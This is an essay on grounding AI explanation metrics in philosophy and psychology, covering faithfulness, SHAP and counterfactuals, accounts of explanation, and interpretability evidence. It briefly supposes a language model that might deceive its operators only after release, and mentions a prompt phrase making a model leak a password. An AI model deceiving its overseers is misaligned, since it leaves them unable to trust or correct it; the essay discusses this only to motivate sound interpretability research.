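# Social-science research as a basis for metrics of AI explanations, and how such metrics can be tested

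## What an explanation of an AI system is and what a metric has to capture

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science concerned with explaining to people why an AI system produced a particular output. Most present-day systems are models that a learning algorithm has fitted to data, rather than sets of rules written by engineers. A finished model can consist of millions or billions of numbers, none of which is a reason that a person would recognise. Researchers have therefore built many explanation methods, which are procedures that produce an explanation of a system's output or behaviour. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) notes that two methods applied to the same model and the same case can give conflicting explanations. Anyone who builds, buys or regulates such a system then needs a way to tell which explanation is better. A metric is a procedure that scores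 an explanation or the method that produced it. Every metric assumes some view of what makes an explanation good, even if its designers don't state it, and philosophers and psychologists were studying that question decades before there were neural networks to explain.

### One refused loan, explained three ways

Suppose a woman who earns £30,000 a year asks a bank for a loan. The bank's model puts her risk of default at 72%, the bank turns her down, and she asks why.

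One kind of answer is a feature attribution, which gives each fact on her application a score for its contribution to the output. SHAP, which many lenders use, calculates these scores with a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from the model's average output and reveals the applicant's facts one at a time, filling in the hidden facts with values from other people's records. Suppose the average risk is 22% and only two facts matter. Revealing her income first raises the estimate to 42%, and revealing the size of the loan then raises it to 72%. In the other order, the size of the loan raises the estimate to 40%, and her income then raises it to 72%. Income adds 20 points in one order and 32 in the other, so its SHAP score is the average, 26. The size of the loan gets 24. The two scores add up to the 50-point difference between her risk and the average.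 LIME, a rival method, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the application, fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the closest copies, and uses the formula's coefficients as the scores.

A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. Their definition holds every other fact constant, and the ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. A decision usually has more than one counterfactual. The lender might also have approved a smaller loan, or the same loan if the applicant had been ten years older, but she cannot change her age. Wachter and colleagues point out that the smallest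 change is not always the most helpful, and that the choice of counterfactual should take account of which facts can change.

The third answer is available if the bank's model is a language model, because the bank can ask it for an explanation. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, asked three open models for a probability of repayment and a short explanation in the same reply, using a public set of American loan records. Such an explanation is a self-explanation, the model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. For the refused applicant, it might mention a low income for the amount requested and a short time in her job. A self-explanation is the easiest of the three answers to read, but it is more output from the same model, and nothing in the way the model produces it guarantees a connection with whatever drove the 72%.

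Which explanation is best depends on what she, or somebody else, wants to do with it. Wachter and colleagues list three aims for a person receiving an explanation: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to find out what to change for next time. The counterfactual directly serves the last aim. It also helps her contest the refusal if her real income is £40,000 and the bank has the wrong figure. A bank employee who has to check that the model does not rely on postcodes, for example, will get more from attributions over many applications. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) argue that an explanation is an interaction, not a property of statements, and that what counts as one depends on what the recipient needs, already knows and is trying to achieve.

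### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

Whether an explanation is true of the model matters whatever the recipient's purpose. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that led the model to its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

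In a real loan case, an explanation was plausible but not faithful. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a credit model, computed SHAP and LIME attribution scores for its outputs, and had a small language model turn the highest scores into two or three sentences for a loan officer. The language model was describing another model, so this was not a self-explanation. One applicant was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model put the risk of default at 94%. The explanation gave age, income, housing and the venture as reasons for the high risk, but according to the attribution scores, age, income and the venture had all *lowered* it. The explanation also left out the size of the loan, which had the largest score, roughly three times the next.

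The text reads well, and a busy loan officer would probably accept it. We can't tell from one audited case how often such texts go wrong. Pratama and Tseng established that the text contradicted the scores, but not how faithful the scores were to the credit model. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features on this model, but LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP, so the scores are an imperfect standard for checking the text.

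An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Alongside the language models, AlMarri and colleagues used their loan records to train a conventional model built from decision trees, and SHAP showed that it treated a higher interest rate as a sign that the borrower *would* repay. Some applicants who received a faithful explanation of that model would learn that their high interest rate had counted in their favour. Few loan officers would believe this, because lenders charge high rates to the borrowers they trust least. If people rated explanations by how sensible they sound, they would rate this one below a false one that sounded more sensible. A person who sees an odd explanation cannot tell from the explanation alone whether the explanation method has failed or the model really is odd.

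Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of quality should play no part in testing faithfulness, because someone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This seems right about ratings, but people can still help test faithfulness without judging an explanation's quality. In forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list among the ways to test faithfulness, someone uses the explanation to predict the model's output, and the score is how often the prediction is correct.

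The gap between the two properties causes the most worry in self-explanations, where the evidence is also least settled. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four open language models predict loan repayment and then say whether each of 12 numerical features had a positive, negative or neutral effect. They compared the replies with the direction of the SHAP scores over a sample of 250 applications. Agreement ranged from 25% to 67%, depending on the model and the prompt, while guessing would give 33%. Low agreement may not mean that a model misdescribed its own prediction, because the prompt asked for the feature's effect on "the classification task", and a model could describe lending in general correctly and still score badly. The models were also small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

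Work from 2026 is more encouraging about larger models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit an input so that their own prediction would change, by running the edited input. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations from every model tested helped other models predict its behaviour, raising accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Past a modest level of capability, though, size made no consistent difference. The two results on size need not conflict, since one procedure checks whether a stated change works and the other checks whether an explanation helps an outsider, although both are described as tests of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis,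 attributes the problem to the fact that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers use different proxies, each with its own assumptions, and reach conclusions that vary with the task and the model.

### From the explanation to a better decision

Even a perfectly faithful explanation is usually a means to something else. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a four-year programme on explainable AI. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe its intended user as someone who depends on an AI system's decisions, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of the system's alerts to pursue. The programme was based on an assumed chain of effects. The explanation improves the user's mental model (their understanding of the system), which leads to appropriate trust and reliance. The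 user then follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, so the two perform better together.

Hoffman and colleagues, who worked out the measurement side for DARPA, present this chain as a hypothesis. Accounts also differ on the order of its later links. In Hoffman and colleagues' version, trust and performance both follow from the mental model, and neither follows from the other. Gunning and Aha put performance before trust. This difference affects the choice of metric. If better performance resulted from trust, a measure of appropriate trust would be a reasonable early sign of it. If trust and performance are separate effects of the mental model, one can change without the other.

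Each link calls for its own measurement. In the loan case, with a loan officer as the recipient, they might look like this.

| Link | What a researcher wants to know | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Do the stated reasons match what moved the model's estimate? | Change those facts on the application and rerun the model |
| Mental model | Does the officer know how the model will treat other applications? | Have the officer predict its output |
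| Trust and reliance | Does the officer follow good advice and overrule bad advice? | Count how often each happens |
| Performance | Do officer and model together make better lending decisions? | Compare decisions made with and without explanations |

Success at one link does not guarantee success at the next. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a thought experiment in which a system highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to a model. When the model is right, the system highlights random content words, and when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, and they make better decisions even though the explanations are false by design.

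An explanation can also affect real users at some steps of the chain without affecting the later ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested different kinds of explanation on people who could not check a language model's answers. Both the model's reasoning traces and explanations generated afterwards made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. These explanations would have scored well on a metric that counted acceptance. Trust can also fall without good reason. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) cites older research on automation in which errors reduced people's trust without affecting overall performance.

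### Tests with people and tests without

Who takes part in a test largely determines how much of the chain it covers. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sets out three levels of evaluation that most later work has adopted.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. The bank would have loan officers work on loan applications, some with explanations and some without, and count the errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations written by human colleagues, because doing better than no explanation is a weak test. Such studies are slow and expensive, and experts' time is hard to get, but the results bear directly on what the bank cares about.

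Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task. Members of the public might see a loan application and an explanation, then predict the model's output or say what would have to change for the bank to approve the loan. They might instead pick the better of two explanations. Participants are cheap to recruit, and researchers can control the conditions, for instance by imposing a time limit. However, the simplified task may leave out whatever makes the real one difficult.

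Functionally grounded evaluation involves no human participants. A program computes a score from a formal definition, such as the number of features in the explanation, on the assumption that people cope better with fewer features. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most suitable when earlier experiments with people have already supported the definition. They also allow it for immature methods and for cases where an experiment on people would be unethical. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use such metrics and sorted the metrics into 41 groups, but researchers have not agreed on what to aim for. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) reviewed existing surveys and identified eleven measurable criteria, but no threshold for an acceptable value on any of them.

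A count of features is a proxy metric, an easily obtained score that stands in for the outcome that matters. Psychologists have long used proxies, such as questionnaires for depression, because most of what they study cannot be observed directly, and they have terms for the ways a proxy can fail.

- The *construct* is the abstract quality that the questionnaire is for, here depression.
- The *operationalisation* is the concrete procedure that turns the construct into a number, for instance nine questions about the past two weeks, with answers from 0 to 3 that the clinic adds up.
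- *Reliability* is how far repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result, so that a patient whose condition has not changed gets about the same total next week.
- *Construct validity* is how far the evidence supports reading the total as a measure of depression, and not of tiredness or a readiness to complain.
- *Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same construct, such as a psychiatrist's rating of the same patients.
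- *Discriminant validity* is separation from measures of different constructs, so that the total does not simply follow the patient's physical health.

Hoffman and colleagues use the last term for a different property, which is how well a scale distinguishes good explanations from bad ones.

Reliability is easy to achieve with a computed score, because a program that counts the features in an explanation returns the same number every time. Whether that number reflects a loan officer's understanding is a question of construct validity, which researchers can answer only by collecting evidence from people.

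In 2017, the computer scientist Tim Miller complained that researchers in the field rely on their own intuitions about good explanations. Very few papers on explainable AI appear to test their explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) counted those that do in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a large database of research literature, for English-language papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract, and found 18,254 after excluding review articles. Of these, 253 also had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. The team read those 253, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their explanations with people.

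The headline figure of 0.7% is 128 as a share of all 18,254 papers that matched the first search. The same 128 make up 54% of the 237 relevant papers that mentioned human testing. The team did not read the other 18,001 papers, so the 0.7% depends on the doubtful assumption that any paper with a human study would mention it in one of the listed phrases. The search required a word like "user" or "human" just before one of a handful of others, including "experiment", "test", "trial" and "interview", but not "study". A paper whose abstract reported only a "user study" would have been counted as having no human study. Some of the 18,254 papers also did not need one, such as those that use explanations to make scientific discoveries which experts can check directly.

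The true share is therefore probably higher. An earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, put it at one in five. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would leave their figure at 7%, and neither count suggests that testing with people is normal practice. Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and in many of the others, participants only had to say whether the method was explainable, yes or no, or choose between it and an obviously worse alternative.

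## Philosophical accounts of explanation and the criteria they supply

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what separates an explanation from a statement that is merely true. Most of their examples come from physics, chemistry and medicine, but a model's output is also an event that people want to understand. Each of the five best-known accounts would lead to a different metric.

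### Deduction from laws

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, the modern debate starts with the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means "concerning laws"). *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) introduced the model with the example of a mercury thermometer. When the thermometer is plunged into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass. This explanation combines particular facts (the tube is glass, the water is hot) with general laws of expansion, and the movement of the mercury follows logically from them.

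Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation of an event. The description of the event must follow logically from the explanation, the deduction must need at least one general law, the explanation must be testable by observation or experiment, and every statement in it must be true. They added that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, so anyone who had known the facts and laws in time could have predicted the event. By this standard, "The car overturned because a tyre burst" is incomplete, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

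A metric built on this account would measure how much of a model's behaviour follows from the explanation. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that its model rejects anyone who earns under £35,000 and asks for more than £20,000. A researcher could apply that rule to a thousand other applications and count how often the result matches the model's decision. Forward simulation is the same test, except that a person deduces the decisions from the explanation.

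Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), reviews the standard counterexamples to the idea that deducing a fact from laws is enough to explain it. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and this deduction explains the shadow. We can also deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. In another example, a magician casts a spell on some table salt. All salt under such a spell dissolves in water, so we can deduce that this sample will dissolve, although the spell has nothing to do with it.

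Metrics that score only prediction have the same weakness. If low earners in a city live mostly in a few postcodes, the rule "the model refuses people from these postcodes" will correctly predict many refusals, even if the model never receives a postcode. It would score well in forward simulation but give the applicant a false reason.

Prediction can also be too strict a test of an explanation. If a mayor with untreated syphilis develops paresis, a late complication of the disease, the syphilis explains the paresis, even though most people with untreated syphilis never get it. A certain phrase in the prompt might cause a language model to reveal a password one time in fifty. The phrase explains the leak when it happens, but someone who predicted a leak whenever the phrase appeared would nearly always be wrong.

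Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, discuss a proposal that neural networks already have explanations of Hempel's kind, with the network's configuration as the law and the input as the particular fact. They doubt that a configuration is a law. Also, a metric that checked only whether the output could be deduced from the explanation would give a perfect score to a printout of every number in the network, even though nobody could understand it.

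### Causal mechanisms

Wesley Salmon wanted explanations to show how an event came about through causal processes. On this view, a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse, because the pole blocks the sunlight while the shadow does nothing to the pole. Later philosophers developed the idea into accounts of mechanistic explanation, which describes a system's parts, what each part does and how they work together. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, look for explanations of this kind.

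A metric built on Salmon's account would compare the steps in the explanation with the steps by which the network produced the output. An explanation would score lower if it included a step that never happened or left out an important one.

Kitcher objects that a complete causal history can fail to explain an event. In a party trick, someone loops a telephone cord around a pair of scissors so that it looks knotted. The victim can free the scissors easily by starting with one unobvious twist, but otherwise struggles for hours. The shape of the loop explains the failure, because no attempt that starts without the twist can succeed. A record of every pull would not explain it. Kitcher also imagines a city where 1.04 boys are born for every girl over a century. The causal history consists of all the separate conceptions and pregnancies, but the explanation is that natural selection favours equal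 numbers of each sex at reproductive age and more males die before reaching it.

The complete causal history of a neural network's output is the list of every multiplication that led to it. A metric that gave a point for each correct step would rank that list highest. But the list would not show the bank that the model refuses nearly everyone who has recently changed jobs, which is a pattern across many applications.

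### Unification

*Explanatory Unification* (Kitcher, 1981) presented an account based on argument patterns as a way round the difficulties of Hempel's model, and Kitcher's 1989 essay worked it out in detail. An argument pattern is an argument with blanks, together with instructions for filling them in. Newton's laws explain so much because scientists can use the same few patterns for tides, planets and projectiles. For Kitcher, an argument explains its conclusion if it belongs to the set of arguments that makes the best trade-off between few patterns and many conclusions.

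Evaluators therefore cannot score an explanation in isolation. To compute a metric, they would have to collect the explanations of many outputs and count the patterns among them. If one explanation method accounts for ten thousand refusals with six patterns and another needs four hundred, the first scores better.

*Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* argues that the flagpole is a counterexample to this account too, because unification does not require explanation to run in only one direction. A single pattern would let us derive the heights of all sorts of objects from their shadows. Counting patterns also favors trivial ones. The pattern "P, therefore P" yields every accepted statement, so no pattern is more unifying. Kitcher knew of the problem and tried to exclude patterns so loose that anything fits them. The equivalent for the bank is "the model refused because its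 estimate of the risk was too high", which fits every refusal but gives the applicants no useful information. A metric that rewards broad coverage needs a similar safeguard.

### Interventions

James Woodward's account is also causal, but it does not call for a full history. An explanation shows how the outcome would have been different if its causes had been different. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give the example of a plant whose height depends on water and fertiliser:

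height = *a*₁ × water + *a*₂ × fertiliser + unknown influences

The formula is not a law of nature and may fail for other plants, but it still explains this plant's height if it correctly gives the height the plant would have reached with more water. The imagined change has to be an intervention, meaning that it affects the outcome only through the thing changed. A high-pressure hose delivers more water but also damages the plant, so using it is not an intervention on the amount of water. This account also avoids the flagpole problem, because shortening the pole shortens the shadow, while shining a lamp on the shadow doesn't change the pole.

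On this view, an explanation is deeper when it stays correct over a wider range of interventions. Galileo's law of falling bodies works for various heights near the Earth's surface. Newton's laws also give the right answer if the Earth's mass or radius changes, because they include both as variables.

A metric based on this account would test whether what-if questions can be answered correctly from the explanation, using reruns of the model to check the answers. Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual, that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, answers one such question. Hitchcock and Woodward's discussion also offers practical guidance on choosing the questions.

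- Some of the changes must alter the outcome. The plant formula also survives a change in the price of tea in China, and that is no evidence that it explains anything.
- The explanation must hold throughout a range around the actual case. Hitchcock and Woodward construct a doctored version of Galileo's law that is right at a few chosen heights and wrong between them, and compare it to a broken watch. A test at three fixed incomes could be fooled in the same way.
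- The change must not do damage of its own. Researchers often test whether a word mattered by deleting it, but the output may change because the sentence no longer makes sense. This is the hose again.

Accounts that define causes in terms of interventions are usually criticized as circular, because an intervention is itself a causal notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives two sections to this criticism. The circularity matters less to someone testing a network, who can change a number inside it and see what happens. But researchers still need some causal knowledge to tell whether they changed only what they meant to change, as the example of the deleted word shows.

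Hitchcock and Woodward also disagree with Kitcher about which kind of generality makes an explanation good. Kitcher values explanations that cover many different cases, while they value explanations that stay correct for the same case under other conditions. A regulator looking for bias across ten thousand refusals needs the first kind, but an applicant who wants to know what to change needs an explanation that would still be correct for her if her income were different.

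### Who is asking, and why

Bas van Fraassen held that an explanation answers a why-question, and that context determines what the question is. He thought it was a mistake to look for a single explanatory relation between theory and fact. A priest once asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

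In van Fraassen's analysis, a why-question has three parts: the fact to be explained, the alternatives to it (the source of what later researchers call contrast cases), and a relevance relation, which specifies the kind of reason wanted. If someone asks why blood circulates, "because the heart pumps it" and "to carry oxygen to the tissues" are both true, and the context determines which one answers the question.

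A metric based on this account could score an explanation only after someone had specified all three parts. It might then measure how much the explanation raises the probability of what happened compared with the alternatives. "Her income is low" may be a good answer to why the bank refused her loan rather than approving it, but it is a poor answer to why the bank refused her and approved her neighbour, who earns the same.

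Van Fraassen put no limits on the relevance relation, and Kitcher and Salmon showed that this makes his account trivial. For any two true statements A and B, one can define a relation that holds only between them, and A then answers the question "why B?", whatever the statements are about. Van Fraassen also described a tower whose builder chose its height so that it would cast a shadow of a certain length, and argued that in this case the shadow explains the height. Kitcher replied that the builder's plan explains the height and the shadow is only evidence of the plan.

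A metric that left relevance entirely to the recipient would have the same problem. If the recipient believed in astrology, a horoscope would receive a perfect score. Context can determine which true causes are worth mentioning, but the metric also needs an independent test of which causes are real.

### Whether an explanation has to be true

Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the available evidence strongly support an explanation, not that the explanation be true. They rejected this condition because an explanation could then be correct at first and become incorrect when new evidence came in, whereas we would normally say it had been wrong all along.

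Yet scientists often explain with statements they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that exert no force on one another. Hitchcock and Woodward accept explanations that are only approximately true, and they note that deeper theories in biology and the social sciences are often less accurate about particular cases than shallow ones. Catherine Elgin goes further and argues that a well-chosen falsehood can itself give understanding. Michael Strevens is more cautious and accepts an idealisation if what it misdescribes makes no difference to the outcome.

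Some simplification is unavoidable when explaining large models. Schuster and Boge discuss the trade-off Anders Søgaard describes between faithfulness and abstraction. A complete description of the model would be the most faithful explanation, but no one could understand it. Søgaard therefore proposes minimising a weighted sum of the explanation's error and its size.

Suppose one explanation mentions 3 features and mispredicts 10% of decisions, while another mentions 12 and mispredicts 4%. If each feature adds one penalty point and each percentage point of error adds another, the totals are 13 and 16, so the short explanation scores better. If each feature adds only half a point, the totals are 11.5 and 10, and the long one scores better. Schuster and Boge say that the right level of abstraction depends on the purpose. An engineer looking for a fault needs more faithful detail than a user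 deciding whether to trust one output.

The positions on truth lead to different ways of scoring a simplified explanation. If every statement must be true, a metric should deduct marks for each false one. LIME's linear formula would then score badly as a description of most models, though it may predict well for applications close to the one it explains. On Strevens's view, a researcher should vary whatever the explanation leaves out or misdescribes and see whether the output changes. Elgin's view suggests checking whether recipients come to understand what they need to.

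A metric that checked only whether recipients made good decisions would be too lenient. It would pass the system that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, whose highlights helped users but had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Strevens's test would reject those highlights because the highlighted words made no difference to the model's output. It would also reject the loan text that Pratama and Tseng examined, if their attribution scores were right, because the text left out the most important feature. For simplified explanations, Strevens's test seems the most workable of the three because a researcher can run it on the model itself.

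None of this solves what Schuster and Boge call the ground-truth problem, that researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare with. Schuster and Boge suggest looking for agreement instead. Each method should first give consistent results on related cases, and then different methods should agree with one another. They accept that methods can agree and all be wrong.

### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

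Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, turn criteria from several of these traditions into formulas for mechanistic interpretability. They do so partly because two research teams studying the same algorithmic task produced contradictory explanations that both looked valid, and the field had no agreed grounds for choosing between them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanatory virtue as a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true. Explanatory values are the properties that researchers prize, whether or not they indicate truth. To be considered, an explanation must concern the neural network itself, refer to real entities inside it, make testable predictions and trace a causal chain step by step. Explanations that meet these conditions can then be compared by their virtues.

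- *Accuracy* is the probability that the explanation gives to the data researchers already have. *Fruitfulness* is the probability it gives to data they did not have when they devised it.
- *Precision* is high when the explanation makes narrow predictions that rule out a lot.
- *Co-explanation* is how much better the explanation accounts for several observations together than one at a time. *Unification* is the average of this over the data that might turn up.
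- *Simplicity* has three rival measures, which are the number of entities in the explanation, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it.
- *Hard-to-varyness*, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch, means that nobody can easily adjust the explanation to fit awkward new evidence.
- *Nomologicity* means that the explanation appeals to general laws, as Hempel wanted.

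Co-explanation is the logarithm of a ratio. Suppose two applicants differ only in name, and an explanation implies that the model will treat them alike but not which way it will decide. Each refusal has a probability of 1/2, and so does the pair of refusals, because the model will refuse both applicants or neither. If the cases were unrelated, the probability of two refusals would be 1/4. Dividing 1/2 by 1/4 gives 2, whose logarithm to base 2 is 1, so the explanation has one bit of co-explanation. But to use the formula, someone must first turn an explanation in words or diagrams into probabilities, and two people might do this differently.

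Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula for hard-to-varyness doesn't fully match their verbal description of it. They say that modifying a hard-to-vary explanation should make it less successful on new data, after allowing for complexity. Under the formula, an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit increases the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity. But they define accuracy on the data researchers already have, so an explanation could satisfy the formula and still fail on new data.

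The claim that these properties indicate truth is also open to dispute, especially for simplicity. Van Fraassen thought it absurd to suppose that the world is more likely to be simple than complicated. He regarded simplicity as a reason to use a theory, not a reason to believe it, which would make it a value and not a virtue. Experiments can address the separate question of whether people prefer simple explanations. With neural networks, at least, researchers can also investigate the link between simplicity and truth directly, by building a network around a mechanism they already know and checking whether simpler explanations of the network are more often correct.

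Ayonrinde and Jaburi then assess four methods. Clustering sorts inputs or internal states into groups and treats each group as a unit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few components from a large dictionary. Circuit analysis looks for a small set of connected parts that produces a behaviour. Compact proofs evaluate explanations from other methods. A program uses the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the model, and a better explanation gives a higher minimum or a shorter proof. Some of their ratings follow.

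| Virtue or condition | Clustering | Sparse autoencoders | Circuits | Compact proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mechanism | Poor | Moderate | Good | Good |
| Testable predictions | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Unification | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| General laws | Poor | Poor | Poor | Moderate |

Circuit researchers mostly study one circuit at a time and have few general principles about which circuits a network will contain. Sparse autoencoders can produce components that barely affect the model's output, so researchers can adjust the explanation at will. Compact proofs perform best overall, but in 2025 nobody knew how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

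The ratings are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own judgements against a rubric. They show how far each method takes a virtue into account, and a method could take simplicity into account and still produce a bad explanation.

### Causal evidence for claims about a network's insides

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers in the field rely on unexamined philosophical assumptions. One is that every network has a single correct breakdown into parts. Sparse autoencoders find more or fewer components depending on their settings, so one component may split into several narrower ones. Many researchers treat this as a failure to find the true components.

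Williams and colleagues point out that biologists do not expect one correct level of description. A neuron's firing is a single step in one mechanism, but it is also produced by a lower-level mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real. They conclude that researchers should judge a breakdown of a model by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and that the best breakdown for controlling outputs may not be the best for detecting deception. On this view, there may be no "true features" for a metric to score the recovery of.

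They also find that the word "feature" has two meanings. Sometimes it refers to a component inside the network, and sometimes to what the component represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. The distinction matters for a common metric that scores a written description of a component by how well it predicts when the component activates. A high score suggests that the description matches the inputs that activate the component, but not that the component affects what the model does.

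Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that findings about a network's internal workings will generalise reliably only if researchers have the kind of causal evidence their claims require. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question, and illustrate it with a language model that refuses harmful requests.

On the lowest rung, a researcher finds that activity in one layer differs between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers. This shows that the layer's activity can be used to predict refusal, but not that it causes refusal. On the middle rung, the researcher changes the activity and the rate of refusal changes. This shows that the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested, though other parts of the network might have the same effect, and the effect might disappear with new kinds of prompt. The top rung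 concerns a single case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it answered. Evidence from the lowest rung can be enough to pass Hempel's predictive test, which is why the postcode rule passed.

Joshi and colleagues consider top-rung claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This may be too pessimistic about neural networks, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Joshi and colleagues reply that the answer depends on what the researcher holds fixed, and they leave open when such a rerun counts as top-rung evidence.

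In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, and they describe the gaps only as potential. The pilot did not measure whether these claims failed more often in later tests.

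Other researchers, including Nanda and colleagues (2025), prefer a pragmatic approach. They choose a proxy task related to the real goal and judge an interpretability method by its results on that task. Joshi and colleagues object that a method can succeed on the proxy for reasons that do not carry over to the real goal. For instance, classifiers built on the components of sparse autoencoders have failed when the data changed. The objection is strongest where nobody can test the real goal in advance, as with a model that might deceive its operators only after release. Where researchers can test the method on the real task, running that test is a good answer to the objection.

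Like Williams and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues do not insist that a network has a single correct breakdown. They also accept that different tasks need different degrees of certainty about a network's parts. But they want researchers to state which rival descriptions the evidence has not ruled out. This would make it harder to defend a convenient description simply by appealing to its purpose.

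### From criteria to scores

The philosophers' examples show that two constructs differ by presenting one without the other. The shadow predicts the height of the pole without explaining it, and the mayor's syphilis explains his paresis without making it likely. Researchers could check a metric's discriminant validity in the same way, using two rules that predict a lending model's decisions equally well, one based on income, which the model uses, and one based on postcode, which it is not given. A metric that gives both rules the same score does not measure causal relevance.

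Such examples do not show how much each construct should count. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, hard-to-varyness and fruitfulness the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, but they accept that virtues can conflict. When accuracy and simplicity conflict, they recommend explanations that cannot be improved on one without getting worse on the other. This rules out explanations that are worse than another on both counts, but whoever sets the weights must still choose among the rest.

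Philosophical examples such as the flagpole also cannot establish that an explanation benefits anyone. Kitcher's account favours giving a loan officer a few patterns that cover thousands of refusals, while Woodward's favours answering what-if questions about the individual application. Finding out which helps officers catch more of the model's mistakes requires giving both kinds of explanation to loan officers and counting the mistakes they catch.

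## Research on how people explain things to one another

Philosophers have mostly asked what an explanation should be like, while psychologists have studied what people do when asked why. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017, often cited as 2019, when a journal published it) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew out four findings for AI researchers. People explain why one thing happened rather than another, select one or two causes from many, and fit the explanation to the person asking. They also find causes more helpful than probabilities.

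*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) turns insights from this kind of research into measurable features of a text. But most of the metrics that Miller's findings suggest also need information that isn't in the text, such as what the recipient already knew.

### Why this rather than that

When there is a famine in India, a local farmer may blame the drought, while an official at the World Health Organization may blame the government for not storing enough food. Both can be right. Lipton uses this example in *Making a Difference* to show that the two people are answering different questions. The farmer explains why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the official explains why there is one in India rather than in other countries.

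Lipton proposed the difference condition, which requires an explanation of why P happened rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q did not happen. Suppose Smith develops paresis and Jones does not. Untreated syphilis explains this contrast if only Smith had it, but not if both men did.

David Lewis had proposed a looser test, under which an explanation must cite a cause of the actual event that would not have been a cause of the alternative. Lewis explained why he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford by citing Monash's invitation. Lipton objects that the invitation would pass this test even if Oxford had also invited Lewis, in which case it would not explain why he chose Monash.

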